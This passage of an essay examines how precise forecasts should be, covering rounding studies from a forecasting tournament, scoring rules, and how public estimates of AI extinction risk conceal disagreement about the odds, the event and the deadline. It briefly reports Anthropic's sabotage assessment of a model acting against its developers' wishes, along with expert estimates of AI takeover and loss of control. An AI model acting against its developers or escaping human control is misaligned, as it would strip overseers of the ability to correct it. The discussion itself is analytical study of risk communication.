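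That example uses an unusually bad phrase. The survey by Wintle and colleagues gives rough figures for ordinary ones. Participants read "likely" as 73% on average, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. A forecaster who uses it to mean 65% therefore loses about 0.023, of which 0.006 comes from the gap between 65% and 73% and 0.017 from disagreement among readers. Participants read "unlikely" as 29% on average, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, so a forecaster who uses it to mean 30% loses about 0.044, nearly all of it from disagreement.

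These losses are 20 to 40 times the 0.001 that the average forecaster loses by rounding to the current US scale. So rounding accounts for only a small part of the accuracy lost by using words, and most of the loss comes from readers disagreeing about what the words mean. At least for ordinary forecasters, the case for numbers depends much more on the surveys of readers than on the tournament.

The comparison makes words look somewhat worse than they are. Some of the spread in surveys comes from respondents carelessly picking round figures, and a well-informed reader won't simply adopt whatever number a phrase suggests. The comparison also relies on every reader taking "65%" at face value.

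### How many bands can a forecaster use?

About half of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of ten, another quarter were other multiples of five, and the rest were figures like 23% or 88%. Mellers and colleagues found that in each of the last three years the average participant used between 22 and 30 different percentages. But using such precise figures doesn't show that forecasters could tell a 23% chance from a 30% one.

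Friedman and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of equal bands at which rounding no longer made the scores detectably worse. That number was 6.1 for the average question, more than seven for 42% of the questions, and 11.3 for the average superforecaster. Each of eleven equal bands is about nine percentage points wide, so this result supports distinguishing 30% from 40%, but not 37% from 38%.

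Ordinary individuals did worse. The paper's simplest statistical model implies about 3.6 bands for a man of average age and forecasting skill who was not a superforecaster, so seven phrases would be more than his record could justify.

Both figures are probably too low, though, because the method counts a loss only if it is statistically significant. Someone who answered few questions may lose accuracy without there being enough data to detect it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that people who answered more questions seemed able to use more bands, but they couldn't tell how much of that came from practice and how much from having more data. It is also likely that each estimate has some error, and that rounding does less harm when the error is large, rather than that people think in a fixed number of bands.

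The researchers also examined who could use finer probability bands. The project had randomly assigned some people to an hour of training in probability and others to work in teams. After allowing for skill, training and teamwork were each associated with an increase of about half a band or slightly more in the number of bands a person could use. Education, numeracy and tests of reasoning style made no detectable difference, which counts against leaving numerical estimates to the mathematically minded.

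### The lowest band

People who discuss AI extinction often give probabilities below 14%, which all fall in the lowest of seven equal bands. Rounding would turn both Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's original 5% into about 7%. It is harder to tell whether this loses accuracy than the overall averages suggest, because rounding in the lowest band made some forecasters more accurate and others less accurate.

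| Forecasts from 0% to 14% | Brier score: mean (median) rounding error | Logarithmic score: mean (median) rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% (−0.5%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% (32.2%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |

A negative number means rounding improved the score. The results for the highest band are identical to those for the lowest, since a 5% chance that something happens is a 95% chance that it doesn't.

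Replacing everyone's low probabilities with 7% slightly improved the whole group's typical score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more, even the mean improved. But superforecasters lost more accuracy from rounding in this band than anywhere else on the scale. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. That is true of the best forecasters, but the table doesn't support it for the whole group.

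Rounding can help an overconfident forecaster. If events she puts at 1% happen 8% of the time, moving her forecasts to 7% makes them more accurate. Rounding can also remove random differences between people. Suppose two forecasters with the same information say 4% and 10% about something that doesn't happen. Their average Brier score is 0.0058, and it would have improved to about 0.005 if both had said 7%. In both cases, rounding loses little information because the exact low percentages didn't contain much.

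*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how much overconfidence can reduce accuracy. It tested several language models on forecasting whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and got a Brier score of 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have got by giving every trial the average completion rate. A statistical correction for its miscalibration lowered the score to 0.148, so coarse answers reduced accuracy much less once they were less extreme. Three other models scored between 0.101 and 0.130 without any correction, though the gap may reflect greater knowledge.

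The tournament can't show whether people distinguish between very small probabilities. To avoid logarithmic scores of minus infinity, the researchers had to change every 0% forecast to 1%. The 888,328 forecasts also covered only 380 questions. A study would need about 460 questions at 3%, and as many at 7%, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the 3% events happen less often.

### Why the Brier score barely registers small probabilities

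Rounding a tiny probability barely changes the Brier score, even if it loses information. If the true probability of a disaster is 0.1% and the reader hears 3%, the error adds (0.03 − 0.001)², or 0.00084, to the expected score. But expected harm is thirty times as large at 3%. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people, that means 240 million expected deaths instead of 8 million.

The difficulty affects average scores across whole tournaments as well as scores for single mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.029 at 3% and 0.001 at 0.1%. An average over many questions therefore depends mostly on those near 50%, so a forecaster can score well overall while being bad at rare events.

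The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities. We can also measure the loss from rounding by its effect on a decision. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units and a precaution that reliably prevents it costs 1. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1%, so rounding does harm only if it moves the probability across that threshold and leads to the wrong choice.

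| True probability | Probability the reader hears | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.00084 | 0.026 | 0.9 |
| 3% | 0.1% | 0.00084 | 0.073 | 2 |
| 50% | 52.9% | 0.00084 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.087 | 0 |

In the top row, the reader spends 1 unit to avoid an expected harm of only 0.1, so she wastes 0.9. In the next row, she saves 1 unit but accepts an expected harm of 3. The Brier score penalizes these mistakes no more than hearing 52.9% instead of 50%. It penalizes hearing 30% instead of 50% almost 50 times as heavily as any of them, although that reader still takes the precaution and loses nothing. The logarithmic score does better on the smaller mistakes, but it also gives its largest penalty to the mistake that has no practical effect.

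These results depend on where the threshold is. If the precaution cost 5 units, it would be worthwhile only above 5%, and confusing 0.1% with 3% would not change the decision. If you calculate the loss from a wrong decision at every threshold from 0% to 100%, setting the harm at 1 unit and weighting each threshold equally, the average is exactly half the Brier loss. The Brier score therefore suits someone whose decision thresholds are spread evenly across that range. It suits a government worried about extinction much less well, because when the harm is enormous, precautions become worthwhile at very low probabilities.

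Researchers can choose scoring rules that put more weight on low probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model with five different rules, including one designed to emphasise low probabilities. All five rules reward honest reporting, but they produced somewhat different forecasters. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. Even in this experiment, the researchers treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% to keep the calculations stable.

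The logarithmic score also has a drawback. If a data set contains some wrongly recorded outcomes, a forecaster can improve her score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even ones she believes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting both scores together with calibration.

*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues by risk and insurance practitioners, asks for proof that better probability estimates bring real benefits and argues that decision makers are usually badly equipped to use them. Friedman and colleagues concede that moving an estimate by a few points often won't change a decision, but they argue that officials make many decisions and can't know in advance which ones will be close enough to a threshold for a few points to matter. That is a reason to keep precise estimates when doing so is easy, but it isn't evidence that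 officials make better decisions with them.

Rounding also loses more accuracy when people multiply probabilities, as Carlsmith does. His six figures for the steps towards catastrophe multiply to 5.1%. If he had used the current US scale, calling his 80% "very likely" and his 95% "almost certain", the midpoints of the six ranges would multiply to 4.1%. The change is small because some of the rounding errors cancel out. But a reader with only the six phrases and the official table could tell only that the product is between about 0.9% and 12%.

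### Is rounding a fair test of precision?

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, calls tests that round probabilities "hot flaming garbage". One complaint is that rounding can improve a forecast by luck. If someone gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens, rounding the forecast to 77% improves its score. This effect mostly evens out over a large set of forecasts. Another complaint is that very coarse rounding moves every forecast to 50%, which improves the score of anyone whose forecasts are worse than chance.

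A more serious complaint about equal percentage bands is that they treat unequal changes in confidence as equal. The steps from 51% to 55% and from 96% to 99.99999% are both about four percentage points, but the second is a far larger increase in confidence. To deal with this, niplav uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. On this scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 50% to 9%.

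In niplav's alternative test, a program converts each forecast to log-odds, adds random noise, converts it back and calculates the logarithmic score. It widens the range of noise until the average score has fallen by 0.01. The test assumes that forecasts contain fine detail if a little noise is enough to cause that fall. The width needed was 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, and 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus. A width of 1.50 can move a 10% forecast to anywhere between 5% and 19%.

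Log-odds are a better scale for small probabilities, but this test doesn't measure how much information forecasts contain. The logarithmic score is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the difference between these is the log-odds. Noise that averages zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged, so it lowers both scores by the same amount on average. The result therefore doesn't depend on the outcomes, and a forecaster who was wrong every time would get the same "precision" as one who gave the same percentages and was right every time.

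The test does respond to how close the forecasts are to 50%, because the same amount of noise lowers the score more there. Metaculus may have come out as the most precise only because its forecasts were less extreme. Outcomes would matter if the test used the Brier score, but a reader replying to *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the score would then no longer fall steadily as the noise increased. That steady fall was the method's main attraction. The rounding method has faults, but it does compare forecasts with what happened.

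### Replications and limits

Nobody appears to have repeated the tournament study on an independent set of forecasts. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) reached much the same conclusions in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, using 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, but that paper was an earlier draft based on the first years of the same tournament. Mellers and colleagues also describe a test, using forecasts from the same project, in which rounding superforecasters' percentages to the nearest ten points made their scores significantly worse. The closest thing to outside evidence is an analysis of Metaculus by a user called tenthkrige, who rounded forecasts expressed as odds. According to niplav, the site's own combined forecasts seemed to support finer distinctions than its community forecasts, though this was hard to judge from a chart.

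The tournament's participants were volunteers. About five in six were men, three-quarters were American, and most had some postgraduate training. They chose to spend their spare time putting numbers on world events, so they may have been unusually good at it. Friedman and colleagues think professional analysts could do at least as well, since they get more training and practice, but the study didn't test analysts as a group.

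The project also never randomly assigned people to use words or numbers. Everyone gave a number, which the researchers later rounded. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst who chooses "unlikely" from an official list must already have decided roughly where her judgement falls on the scale. That seems right for someone who follows the list carefully. But an analyst who writes in words from the start may never form a definite number, and being asked for one might make her think harder or become overconfident. Rounding a finished percentage can't measure either effect.

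Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The researchers found similar results for the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but they had no forecasts about events many years away.

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, scored worded forecasts directly by having readers infer a probability from each one and then scoring those probabilities. This method counts the disagreement between readers that the tournament study leaves out. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used a version of it to compare analysts' written reports with a prediction market's forecasts of the same events. But the reports and the market differed in who made the forecasts as well as in how the forecasts were expressed, so the comparison can't isolate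 the effect of using words on accuracy.

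## What disagreement do worded statements of AI risk conceal?

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about AI, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. None of the signatories had to say how likely extinction was, when it might happen or what governments should do about it.

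The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. A news report reposted on the site techyes adds that they cut the text to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, announced the statement on LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction*, writing that he hoped it would make extinction from AI a more respectable topic.

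The only hint about the size of the risk is a loose comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who accepted Toby Ord's estimates for those two dangers could honestly sign whether they put the risk from AI at 0.1%, the same as nuclear war, or at 10%, a hundred times higher.

### What signatories have said elsewhere

Several signatories have given estimates in interviews. The table leaves out Hinton because he has given enough estimates to need a separate table.

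| Signatory | Date | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | December 2023 | Above 80% | "Doom" | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Above 0% | "Doom" | None stated |
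| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above 0% | "Doom" | None stated |

These are only a few of the signatories, and people with striking estimates are probably more willing to give them in public. Still, the estimates vary widely for people who agreed on the same sentence. Hendrycks's own estimate had quadrupled from about 20% in two years, and he could have signed the statement at either number.

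Altman and Hassabis have hardly given numbers. Both put the risk "above 0%", which rules out almost nothing. Altman added that he thought the risk big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis that he thought it worth careful research. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25%, but that is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could describe many different futures.

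Bengio explained his 20% figure with two estimates. He thought there was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have had other reasons for settling on 20%.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10%

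Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. People quote his estimate of the risk more than almost anyone's, usually as "10% to 20%".

| Date | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None stated |
| June 2024 | Above 50%, or 10–20% after allowing for other people's views | "Existential threat" | None stated |
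| Late 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control away from humans | None stated |
| September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | Ten years |
| October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" |

The 2023 figure comes from *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The two figures that follow the 2024 question session come from Madhyamam Online's *AI could pose an existential threat*, which covered a BBC radio interview, and from TechSpot, which covered a CBS interview.

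Hinton's number has barely changed since 2024, although the event and the deadline it refers to have both changed. This is odd because AI could take control and leave people alive, and "eventually" is a longer time than 30 years, so losing control at some point should be more likely than going extinct within three decades. Hinton may think that one would nearly always lead to the other. Or he may not have meant the number as a specific estimate of either.

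Hinton's own comments support the looser reading. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the figure was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He had already told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making "a wild guess". *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described the risk of losing control in words, calling it significant, and said that experts were guessing at the odds.

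Hinton therefore uses "10%" much as other people use "serious", but his audience still learns more from the number, because "serious" would not have excluded 1%. His September remark came after Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) has the "not unreasonable" quotation. A fuller account of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that he thought it would be silly to say only 1%, though nobody knew how to work out the right figure.

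Hinton told an audience at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that he personally put the risk above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He arrived at 10–20% by taking their opinions into account. That is a sensible way to form a belief, but it makes published numbers hard to combine. Suppose one expert privately thinks the risk is 50% and another thinks it is 2%, and each moves towards the other before speaking. They may both announce 15%, and a listener would mistake these for two independent estimates.

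### What surveys find

Interviews show what a few famous people think. Surveys reach more people and ask everyone the same question, so they also show how much the question matters.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None | 10% |
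| AI researchers, 2023 | The same as in the top row | 100 years | 5% |
| 59 people at a gathering of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

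The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, but according to its *FAQ*, the results had not been published as of October 2025.

The medians of 5% hide a lot of disagreement. On the question with a 100-year deadline, the mean answer was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A journalist could truthfully write either that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe is unlikely or that a large share of researchers see a serious risk of it.

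Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5%. But losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from who answered. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. These numbers shouldn't be taken as accurate to within a factor of two.

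Critics doubt that the survey represents the field, and Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. The last point is the most convincing, since people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey to publicise it. But it also suggests that many of the answers rest on little thought.

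The 2026 gathering has the opposite problem. People mostly attend a meeting of AI safety leaders because they think the danger is large, so the median estimate of 25% and mean of 34% are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

The newest figures for forecasters come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked for estimates under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. The institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the medians were 0.08% and 1%, a more than twelvefold increase.

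Two experts can agree completely about how dangerous advanced AI would be and still give different numbers, because they disagree about how soon anyone will build it. Quoting either number without the expert's assumption about progress makes a disagreement about timing look like one about danger.

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. A headline that experts expect AI to cause "major harm" would be accurate, but many readers would probably picture something far worse than 50 deaths.

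### When "doom" means different things

The same people give very different numbers when the event changes. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which Hadshar describes. The experts' median was 3% for AI causing extinction by 2100 and 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and about 2.1%. Each group's median was four to six times higher for the wider catastrophe than for extinction, and the experts' medians were six to eight times higher than the superforecasters'. Not knowing which event a number refers to can therefore mislead a reader nearly as much as not knowing which group gave it.

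The same gap can appear between one person's estimates. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, but the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. Either figure could be listed as his p(doom). Three years later he warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He named the event and a rough timeframe but didn't give the odds.

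Signatories of the 2023 statement named extinction, but many people now add something like "or similarly bad outcomes", a phrase the researcher Samuel Marks used in September 2026. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. He also notes that being killed by a virus someone designed with AI and living under machines that dominate humanity are different harms, and that we would guard against them in different ways. Better public health would help against the virus but do much less about the machines.

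A philosopher might argue that permanently losing all control over the future is about as bad as extinction, because either way humanity never gets the future it could have had. That position is defensible, but a signatory or reader might not share it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by spelling out the event. In a 2023 study at the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for example, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is too cumbersome for a petition, but it leaves little doubt about what people's numbers refer to.

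### When people have different deadlines

That study also shows how much the deadline can matter. Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for weeks. The worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years instead, and widened the event to include large falls in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

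The wider event explains part of this, and with 22 participants the exact figures mean little. But many of the sceptics evidently expected things to happen more slowly, rather than thinking that AI was safe. Both groups could have signed a statement that AI poses "a serious long-term risk to humanity", and a reader would not have guessed how much they disagreed about this century.

Even a shared number can hide a disagreement over timing. Suppose two people in 2026 both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but one means by 2036 and the other means by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the earlier date implies about 1% a year and the later one about 0.14%. Over the next three years, the risk would be 3.1% for the earlier date and 0.4% for the later one. A government choosing rules for those three years would need to know which date each person meant.

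People sometimes give a deadline without a probability. In the headline of *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Bengio warns that extinction could happen within ten years, but the headline doesn't include how likely he thinks it is. Hinton told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. His 10–20% estimate stayed the same as the timeline shrank. If he meant both figures literally, his estimate of the yearly risk has risen several-fold, which readers couldn't learn from the percentage alone.

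### Can people agree on an action without agreeing on the odds?

The obvious defence of the 2023 statement is that its signatories didn't need to agree on the odds. Two neighbours can share the cost of a fire alarm even if one thinks a fire is ten times as likely as the other does. If a few hundred people had needed to agree on a probability of extinction first, they would probably still be arguing, and governments would have received no statement.

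Whether the defence works depends on what the action costs. Say that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that a policy removes a share s of the risk at a cost of C. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at p, the policy is worthwhile if

p × s × 100 > C

The figures below are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the policy.

| Policy | Share of risk removed | Cost | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
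|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report accidents | 10% | 0.005 | 0.05% |
| Governments delay the most powerful systems | 50% | 1 | 2% |
| Governments ban such systems for decades | 90% | 10 | 11% |

A signatory who puts the risk at 0.1% should support accident reports but oppose the delay, which would cost 1 unit and have an expected benefit of only 0.05. One who puts it at 10% should support both, because the delay's expected benefit is then 5 units, but should still oppose the ban, whose expected benefit falls just short of its cost. One who shares Hendrycks's estimate of 80% should support all three.

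All of these people can honestly call the risk "a global priority". For accident reports, their differences don't matter, so arguing over numbers would waste time. But a minister who took their signatures as support for the delay would be wrong about some of them, and she couldn't tell how many.

People can agree on a number and still disagree about the delay. If it protects people for only three years, the two people who both said 10% disagree about it, because one puts the risk over that period at 3.1% and the other at 0.4%. Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on what someone means by "doom". The threshold is a 2% risk if they mean extinction, but 20% if they mean a collapse only a tenth as bad.

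Signatories can avoid much of this problem by naming the policy they want. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures. Constantin mentions no agreed odds, and the signatories didn't need any. Each presumably thinks the risk is high enough to justify such a body. A minister can learn more from that than from the word "priority", because it puts a rough lower limit on every signatory's estimate.

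Disagreement can return when someone has to fill in the details, such as how strict the standards should be and who pays for them. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, compares this to the Covid pandemic. Everyone agreed that there was an emergency, and American governors quickly received broad emergency powers, but it then took months to work out which businesses were essential and when they could reopen.

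The 2023 statement aimed only to counter the common belief that nobody who worked on AI took extinction seriously. Its vagueness mattered little for that purpose, because a few hundred signatures from leading figures in the field were enough to refute the belief, whether the signatories had 1% or 50% in mind. The signatures were much weaker evidence about how far governments should go. AI Impacts says it publishes researchers' guesses to counter the same belief, even though the guesses may be poor forecasts.

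The signatories wanted to show that they shared a concern, and a petition can do that without giving odds. Kent's Board had less excuse for its "serious possibility", because its job was to tell officials how likely an invasion was, and an assessment usually needs odds to do that.

### What companies mean by "very low"

An AI company can publish a risk assessment of its own model without winning over hundreds of independent signatories. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own, against its developers' wishes, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company described this event with some care and called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", but did not give a percentage for the phrase.

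METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but criticised parts of the argument. Outside review is valuable, particularly for checking the reasoning, but two organisations can both accept "very low" with different probabilities in mind, as the members of Kent's Board did with their phrase. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic and METR meant one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, which for a catastrophe is a thousandfold difference in expected harm.

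In April 2026 Anthropic again described the overall risk as very low in its report on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but added that it was higher than for earlier models. The comparison is useful because readers learn that the risk rose, though not by how much. It could have risen by a tenth or by a factor of ten, and "very low" might fit both. If the company keeps the phrase for several more models, each a little riskier than the last, readers won't be able to tell how much the risk has grown in total.

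Companies have a fair reason not to give a figure here. Their evidence is a mixture of tests, monitoring and argument, and nobody knows how to turn it into a probability with much confidence. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would partly solve this problem. Though imprecise, it would let METR say whether it agreed and let readers compare the report with the next one.

The same company can also sound alarmed and calm within days. Parra-Orlandoni points out that in September 2026 Amodei warned that misaligned AI could cause "catastrophic damage", and that six days later Anthropic announced outside evaluators in the ordinary language of tests and safeguards. She thinks that talk of danger calls for emergency measures and talk of risk calls for audits, and that people used to one kind of talk tend to dismiss the other. Her example is the economist Raghuram Rajan, who told central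 bankers in 2005 that financial innovation had raised the still small chance of a "catastrophic meltdown". People remembered the meltdown but forgot that he had called the chance small, and many dismissed him.

Someone could believe both of Anthropic's messages without contradiction, because Amodei's 25% is about how the whole development of AI might turn out, with no deadline, while "very low" is about what one existing model might do. Putting a number on "very low" would make the gap between the two claims look larger, and readers would still need the event and the deadline to understand the gap.

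## Are numerical estimates misread too?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

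Hubinger gave a probability, an event and a deadline, as advocates of numbers recommend. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the reply sounded like a threat to him.

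### What the headlines kept

McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (Fox Business, 2026) keeps both the number and the deadline in its headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out the deadline. Maxwell's headline keeps the deadline but changes "more than 10%" to "10%". Maxwell also writes that the risk applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post.

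Some headlines left out the number. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaces both the number and the decade with "soon". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gives the number in a subheading, but changes "within the next decade" to "within the decade", which some readers will take to mean by 2030. An Axios explainer opened by saying that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that would also be true of a one in a billion chance.

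The word "could" caused another problem. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that it will be able to, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will. Hubinger almost certainly meant the stronger claim, and his critics understood him that way. But several headlines combined "could" with the percentage, much as Kent's colleagues wrote "we believe it likely".

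Half a dozen headlines show that editors can turn a number back into words, although they are not a systematic sample. But wherever the number appeared, it stayed at or just above 10%. If Hubinger had written "a serious chance", readers would probably have inferred a much wider range of probabilities. His critics mostly complained that the number made his belief look better supported than it was.

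### Gold, Shendruk and Cantrill

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) that giving a probability implies expertise and evidence. He says that when most non-technical people hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title, they assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists debating Covid, by contrast, had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepts that technical people find subjective probabilities useful for comparing and updating beliefs. He wants AI researchers to explain publicly how things could go wrong, without making up a number.

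Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She thinks the 10% sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something that others don't, and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. She calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a chance of rain is based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of safety data, but an estimate of AI extinction is based on the speaker's reputation. She doesn't think averaging helps, because the average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

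Shendruk claims that Hubinger's number has little basis and that readers think it has more than it does. These claims need different evidence, since the first could be true even if every reader understood that he was guessing. She supports the first partly by quoting AI researchers' admission that experts forecast poorly, but that doesn't establish her stronger claim that their guesses are no better than anyone else's. She offers no evidence about readers, although she misreads the estimate herself by giving the deadline as 2030, when a decade from September 2026 runs to 2036. Fitting the same 10% into the shorter period more than doubles the yearly risk.

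Both writers address a subject that Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, had already approached differently. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) admits that as a first-year student he and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People panicked and switched off their machines, and some lost work in the week before finals. When the friends explained that it was a prank, some people didn't believe them. Cantrill concludes that the public has to trust experts at some level, so experts who spread fear do damage that later evidence can't easily undo. He adds that once enough experts are frightened, their number starts to look like evidence, even if many of them caught the fear from one another.

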